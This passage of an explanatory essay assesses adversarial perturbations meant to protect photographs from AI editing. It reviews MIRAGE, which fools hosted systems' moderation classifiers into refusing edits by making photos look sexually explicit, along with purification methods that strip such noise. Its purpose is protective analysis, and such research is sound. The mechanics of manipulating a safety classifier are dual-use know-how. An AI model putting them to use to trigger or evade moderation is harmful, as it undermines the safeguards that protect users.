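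A more suitable test would check whether each output still looks like the subject and whether it shows the requested harmful edit. Protection fails only if both are true. DeContext's main tests measure resemblance to the subject, and TarPro's measure whether the harmful edit appears, but the table has no method with reported results for both together.

These rates describe single edits, but a stranger can repeat the same request with different random noise. If each attempt has an independent 15% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or about 80%. The true figure is probably lower, because the protection stops every attempt on some photographs and hardly any on others. Researchers could measure it directly by editing each protected photograph ten times and counting the photographs with at least one successful edit.

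## How well perturbations protect photographs in practice

Researchers have mostly tested protective perturbations on open-weight editors, often the same editor they used to compute the perturbations. A stranger who wants to alter someone's photograph may well use a hosted system such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok instead. In June 2026, Nasery and colleagues tested perturbations on such systems. They used 148 pictures: 100 from a general collection of editing tasks, each with its own instruction, and 48 high-resolution photographs of people, all with an instruction to put the person in an office.

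They first tried four earlier protections, which they computed on the open-weight editor FLUX.2 Klein with a budget of 16/255. A fifth method, SquareAttack, alters a picture by trial and error to raise its score in OpenAI's public moderation tool. The last row is their own method, MIRAGE, with the same budget. The numbers are the percentages of edits that the system refused or got wrong:

| Protection | Grok Imagine | GPT-Image-2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image |
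|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 2.0 | 7.4 | 10.8 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 2.0 | 12.8 | 5.4 |
| BlurGuard | 2.0 | 9.5 | 8.8 |
| TDAE | 7.4 | 14.2 | 12.2 |
| SquareAttack | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| MIRAGE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 88.5 |

PhotoGuard's 2% on Grok is three pictures out of 148. Editing models also fail on some unprotected photographs, so the earlier methods probably had even less effect than the table suggests. Examples in the paper show that PhotoGuard and TDAE spoiled edits on FLUX.2 Klein itself, but the effect didn't carry over to the commercial systems, even for TDAE, which was designed to transfer.

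### Making a photograph look forbidden

MIRAGE targets the system's moderation classifier rather than the editing model. It changes the photograph so that the classifier flags it as forbidden content and the system refuses to edit it, whatever the instruction. For example, the classifier flags a photograph as pornography even though people still see a woman at a bus stop.

Companies keep their classifiers secret, so Nasery and colleagues used eight public models as stand-ins. Most of these turn a picture or a text into an embedding, much as ArcFace does with a face, except that the numbers describe the content of the whole picture. The objective is

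$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{y\in T}\cos\big(F_i(x+\delta),\,F_i(y)\big),$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $\delta$ the perturbation, $F_i$ the $i$-th public model and $T$ a small set of forbidden targets, in this case five sexually explicit images and three texts. The inner sum measures how closely one model thinks the photograph resembles the targets, and the outer sum adds up the models. The search for $\delta$ is the usual pixel-by-pixel one, with 5,000 rounds.

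A picture that looks explicit to eight models will probably look explicit to a ninth that the photo's owner has never seen. The number of models mattered most when the noise was faint. With a noise budget of 8/255, Grok refused 52% of the photographs of people when the method used four models and 75% when it used eight.

Most of the public models work on small pictures, typically 224 or 336 pixels wide, so noise that works against them on a shrunken copy may have little effect at full size. MIRAGE therefore also compares random patches of the full-size photograph with the targets. Without the patches, the figure for Grok fell from 75% to 17%.

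The type of forbidden content also mattered. At the full budget, Gemini refused all of the photographs of people with sexual targets, but 27% with violent ones. This fits the results from EditSafetyBench, where Gemini and GPT Image also reacted most strongly to sexual pictures.

MIRAGE needs fairly strong noise to work reliably. These are the refusal rates for the 48 photographs of people:

| System | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
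|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 7.1% | 50.0% | 89.6% | 100% |
| Grok | 4.8% | 22.9% | 77.1% | 100% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.7% | 75.0% | 100% |

At 16/255, all three systems refused every photograph of a person, so the misses in the main test were apparently all among the 100 general pictures. This is encouraging for portraits, but with only 48 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%.

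### After ordinary processing and deliberate countermeasures

Photographs are usually altered before they reach strangers, and these changes can weaken the protection even when nobody intends harm. Nasery and colleagues found that all three systems still refused all 48 photographs after JPEG compression, slight blurring, shrinking to half size or a simulated screenshot. Converting the photographs to black and white lowered Gemini's refusal rate to 77%. The worst result came from imitating a social network's square preview picture, which lowered GPT-Image-2's refusal rate to about 72%.

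Deliberate countermeasures weakened the protection much more. One that used a general-purpose image model lowered refusals to 56% on GPT-Image-2, 65% on Gemini and 78% on Grok. The most effective one that still used the commercial systems lowered refusals to 12.5% on Gemini and Grok according to the paper's text, but to between 6% and 11% on all three systems according to its table. Some of the pictures that got past the filters were badly distorted or showed a different person. Counting those as protected raises the protection rate to 48% on GPT-Image-2, but only to 15% on Gemini and 12.5% on Grok. The attackers in this test also used less computing time than the defenders.

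These results can also become outdated. MIRAGE's success against Grok fluctuated between early and mid-June, apparently because the company changed its filters without announcing it. The tests predate OpenAI's description of how it checks photographs and instructions together, so they can't show how that check treats a protected photograph.

### Editors without a filter

MIRAGE works by triggering a moderation classifier, so an open-weight editor run at home without one edits the photograph more or less as usual. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a PhotoGuard-style term to the objective. They show a few pictures that the hosted systems refused to edit and a local editor edited badly, but the photograph's owner would need to know which local editor to protect against.

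In *VETO*, Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) protect photographs from open-weight editors with perturbations that spread the editor's attention so evenly over the image that it can't pick out the details it needs. They counted an edit as successful only if it followed the instruction, preserved the person or scene, and looked convincing. On 300 synthetic pictures, a perturbation budget of only 4/255 cut the success rate of the editor FLUX.2 from 81% to 3.3%. The same perturbations worked on four variants of FLUX.2, where between 1% and 6% of edits succeeded.

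That is much better than earlier methods did on these editors, although an unconvincing fake can still humiliate someone. But at this budget, cropping or JPEG compression could weaken the perturbation substantially, a problem MIRAGE doesn't share. Grebe and colleagues made a sturdier version with twice the budget, but after processing similar to a social network's, edits still succeeded at 55% of the rate for unprotected photographs. Someone who protects a photograph with VETO and posts it on an ordinary website may therefore lose much of the protection during the upload.

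### How well the noise survives removal

Purification means processing a protected picture so that the perturbation loses its effect. Several teams with no stake in the protections have tested it, and their results mostly suggest that perturbations are not reliable protection.

In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six protections, including PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist, on 2,100 editing tasks. All six used a perturbation budget of 16/255 and targeted an older Stable Diffusion editor. With a protection called DiffusionGuard, the edit of the protected photograph differed from the edit of the original by about 44 brightness steps per pixel value. JPEG compression reduced this difference to 31 steps, and the researchers' purifier reduced it to 28. Compressing an unprotected photograph before editing changed the result by about 20 steps, so a large part of the remaining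 difference probably did not come from the protection.

The same study suggests that when a perturbation doesn't transfer to an image editor, editing the picture can remove the perturbation. This doesn't happen with an image classifier, which leaves the picture unchanged, but an editor redraws it and can leave out the noise. A user who has never heard of protective perturbations could sharpen a photograph with such an editor and pass on an unprotected copy.

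Tang and Bharati (2026) are more optimistic that protection survives ordinary processing. In *PREEMPT*, they conclude that compression, blurring and cropping are generally not enough to defeat PhotoGuard, Mist, AdvDM and a fourth method. However, in that part of their test they compared the processed photograph with the original and didn't have an AI model edit it. This shows that software still reacts to the noise, which is weaker evidence than a failed edit. Their tests with AI edits used two old models, InstructPix2Pix and Stable Diffusion 2.1.

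Removing protective perturbations no longer requires special software. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…*, found that general-purpose image models could remove the protection in all eight of their case studies, and that this required no knowledge of how the protection worked. In the four case studies that compared them with purpose-built removal methods, the general models did better. Only one of the protections was meant to stop the manipulation of faces, while the others included watermarks and defences for artists. Still, two findings matter for photographs of people: more capable models removed the noise better, and both of the researchers' attempts to design perturbations that resist removal failed.

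*Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, published in February 2026, reports a better result. Its single perturbation, designed to protect many pictures, remained highly effective after one kind of purification. The developers ran this test themselves, and they concede that a shared perturbation tends to be more visible than one made for a particular picture.

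### What happened with the artists' tools

Artists have used perturbations much more widely than people protecting snapshots. Glaze, the best-known tool, is meant to stop a model from learning an artist's style. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They trained a model on 18 protected pictures by each of ten artists, then asked people to compare its output with that of a model trained on the unprotected originals.

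The score was how often people preferred the output from protected pictures to the output from unprotected ones, so 50% meant the protection had achieved nothing, and a perfect tool would score close to zero. With the most effective removal method, the median score was above 40% for every tool. Glaze did badly even when nobody tried to remove it, scoring 30%, whereas its developers' own tests implied at most 10%. Small changes in the training software seem to have caused the difference.

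Imitating a style from 18 pictures is a different task from editing one photograph, so these percentages don't apply directly to the woman at the bus stop. But like the people who used the artists' tools, she would have no way to check whether the protection worked on software she didn't control. Hönig and colleagues worry that an ineffective tool can leave artists worse off than no tool, because some will publish pictures they would otherwise have kept private. Someone who posts a beach photograph because an app has marked it "protected" takes the same risk.

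### The argument from timing

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that better perturbations won't solve the problem. They studied Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that alter people's pictures so that a face-recognition system trained on them learns the wrong features. The argument goes like this:

1. The user chooses a perturbation before posting the picture, and can't change it once somebody has copied the file.
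2. The operator of the recognition system chooses the software later, and can wait for a better version.
3. The perturbation therefore has to work on every future system, while the operator needs only one system on which it fails.
4. An improved perturbation helps with new pictures but does nothing for the copies that people already have.

The photo-protection tool Fawkes came out in July 2020 and was ineffective against a recognition model from March 2021. Its developers' updated version fooled the model it targeted every time but failed on newer ones. Users of the old version couldn't restore their protection by switching, because when half of a person's pictures had the old protection and half had the new one, the targeted model misidentified that person only 6% of the time.

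The argument also applies to photo editing, though this isn't obvious. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that the advantage reverses when someone disguises their face from a system already in place, because the person in disguise then moves last. A perturbation against editing resembles a disguise in that it acts when the software runs, not while it learns. But the order of events is the same as for Fawkes, because the stranger chooses the editor after the photo is perturbed.

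Hönig and colleagues make the same argument about generative AI. After they shared their results, Glaze's developers released a new version that resists the methods in the study. Artists could use it for new work, but all the pictures they had already published using an older version remained just as vulnerable.

A perturbation can't be relied on to last, but a temporary one may still be useful. Protection against face recognition has to hold for years, because someone can be identified from a ten-year-old picture, but much of the editing abuse on X happened soon after the victim posted. Strangers asked Grok to undress Julie Yukari within a day of her post, when a perturbation that worked for six months would still have been effective. It would do little against a former partner who saves the photograph and edits it after the protection stops working.

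### Does a higher cost deter people?

Nasery and colleagues know MIRAGE can't stop everyone, so they present it as a way to make abuse harder. This goal is reasonable because many of the casual users behind the flood on X probably wouldn't have looked up how to remove a perturbation. *Copying As Defense*, a study from October 2026, similarly argues that protection isn't worthless just because processing can weaken it, as long as developers say exactly which editor and which kind of edit they tested.

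The extra work for an abuser may be small, though, and it is decreasing. Zhao and colleagues' purifier took about a minute per picture on a consumer graphics card, while MIRAGE takes 15 minutes on a data-centre card to protect one picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Once one person has a clean copy, they can also post it, and everyone else in the thread can edit it without any of that extra work.

It is unknown how many people would give up after a refusal. Zhang and colleagues surveyed protective methods and found little evidence from outside controlled benchmarks, and in most tests the attackers made no serious attempt to get around the protection. A trial on a real platform could settle this better than another benchmark, by comparing how often protected and unprotected photographs end up in reported fakes.

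Deterrence also helps some victims more than others. If 90 of 100 strangers gave up, a woman harassed by a crowd would face far fewer fakes, but that rate would not help a woman whose only harasser was an ex-boyfriend determined to keep trying.

### Protection at upload

Platforms could apply the perturbation themselves. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, a 2021 paper on a related technique, suggests that social media companies could protect users' pictures from face-recognition scrapers this way. If platforms did the same against editing, users wouldn't need technical knowledge or a graphics card. The platform could add the noise after shrinking and compressing the picture, so its own processing wouldn't damage the noise. This approach would also protect photographs posted by a user's friends.

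A platform that kept the original photographs could weaken the timing argument by computing new perturbations when a new editor appeared and replacing the pictures on its site. Copies that people had already saved would keep the old perturbations, but anyone who downloaded a photograph after that would get the updated version.

Computing power is an obstacle. A platform that received a million photographs a day and protected each with MIRAGE, at 15 minutes apiece, would need 250,000 hours of computing a day, or more than 10,000 graphics cards running continuously. Grebe and colleagues needed about 70 seconds per picture for VETO, on a more powerful card and at a lower resolution, which would still require about 800 cards. A large company could afford this but would need a good reason to pay for it.

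Many platforms have little incentive to add protective perturbations to their users' photographs. X and Grok belong to the same group, and a company that sells photo editing is unlikely to make photographs harder to edit. If such a company wanted to protect its users, it could block its own editor from working on their posts, which costs almost nothing and leaves the pictures unchanged. Perturbations would add protection only against other companies' editors and open-weight models. MIRAGE would be an awkward choice for a platform that screens uploads for nudity, because the platform's filter might flag family photographs that MIRAGE had protected.

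### Side effects

Nasery and colleagues call the perturbation imperceptible but show that higher budgets leave visible artifacts. At a budget of 4/255, the noise is much fainter, but Gemini refused edits to only one photograph in six. Noise is easier to see on a smooth sky or an evenly lit cheek than on a busy street. The owner has to choose between a better-looking photograph and a safer one without knowing whether anyone will try to edit it.

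MIRAGE makes the system refuse every edit to a protected photograph, including harmless ones such as brightening the picture or blurring a child's face. The owner can avoid this by keeping the original and editing that, but a relative who has only the posted copy will see an unexplained message about a policy violation.

**False flags on accounts.** The company's software classifies that cousin's request as an attempt to edit pornography. Companies can close the accounts of people who repeatedly trigger their filters, which may be a bigger problem for the cousin than a failed edit. Nasery and colleagues measured refusals but not what happened to accounts, so the size of this risk is unknown.

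Noise like MIRAGE's could do the most harm on photographs of children, which parents have good reason to protect. MIRAGE's standard targets are sexually explicit, and a filter that detects both a child and apparent sexual content might classify the picture as abuse material, which US companies report to the national hotline. It would be unwise for parents to add this kind of noise to a child's picture until someone has tested how the filters respond.

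If many people used MIRAGE, companies would get complaints about refused holiday snaps, which would give them a reason to retrain their classifiers. Nasery and colleagues reply that companies prefer a wrong refusal to a harmful picture, because the harmful picture can bring lawsuits and bad publicity. That is partly true, but OpenAI has said it wants fewer blanket refusals. A company can also fix this mistake without loosening its rules on real pornography. It would only need to collect protected pictures and train the classifier to recognise them.

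Perturbed photographs may be easy to recognise. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a detector on pictures altered by Fawkes and LowKey. It found 99.8% of the altered pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were altered. A well-meaning company could use such a detector to refuse edits the owner doesn't want, without accusing the user of anything. But here too an opt-out mark would be simpler, and it would not trigger pornography filters.

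### Who has to do the work

Perturbations require people at risk to protect their own photographs. At MIRAGE's speed, someone with 200 photographs online would need about 50 hours on a data-centre graphics card to protect them all. They would then have to replace every picture, follow the news about new image editors and perhaps start again. An abuser would need to find only one unprotected photograph.

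There will usually be an unaltered picture of the person online. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single such picture could greatly reduce the protection that Fawkes and LowKey gave against facial recognition, and that most people had unaltered pictures online before the tools existed. The problem is more direct with editing, because the abuser can edit the unaltered picture itself. Deleting it from a profile doesn't remove the copies in archives or on other people's phones.

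People also can't protect the pictures on other people's cameras. Yukari posted her photograph herself, so she could have protected it. Wedding guests can't do that for the photographer's pictures, nor can an employee for those a colleague takes at the office party. A school or an employer that publishes photographs could add the perturbation for the people in them, which would be a better use of the technique than leaving it to each person.

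Expecting people to protect their own photographs also exposes them to blame. If protection apps became common, a woman who reported a fake might be told that she should have used one, much as the police advised Amani Al-Khatahtbeh to make her account private. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that people should look to legislation instead of perturbations for protection from face recognition. For photo editing, a woman who wants to share a picture this week can reasonably use a perturbation as well, as long as she would be willing to post the picture without one.
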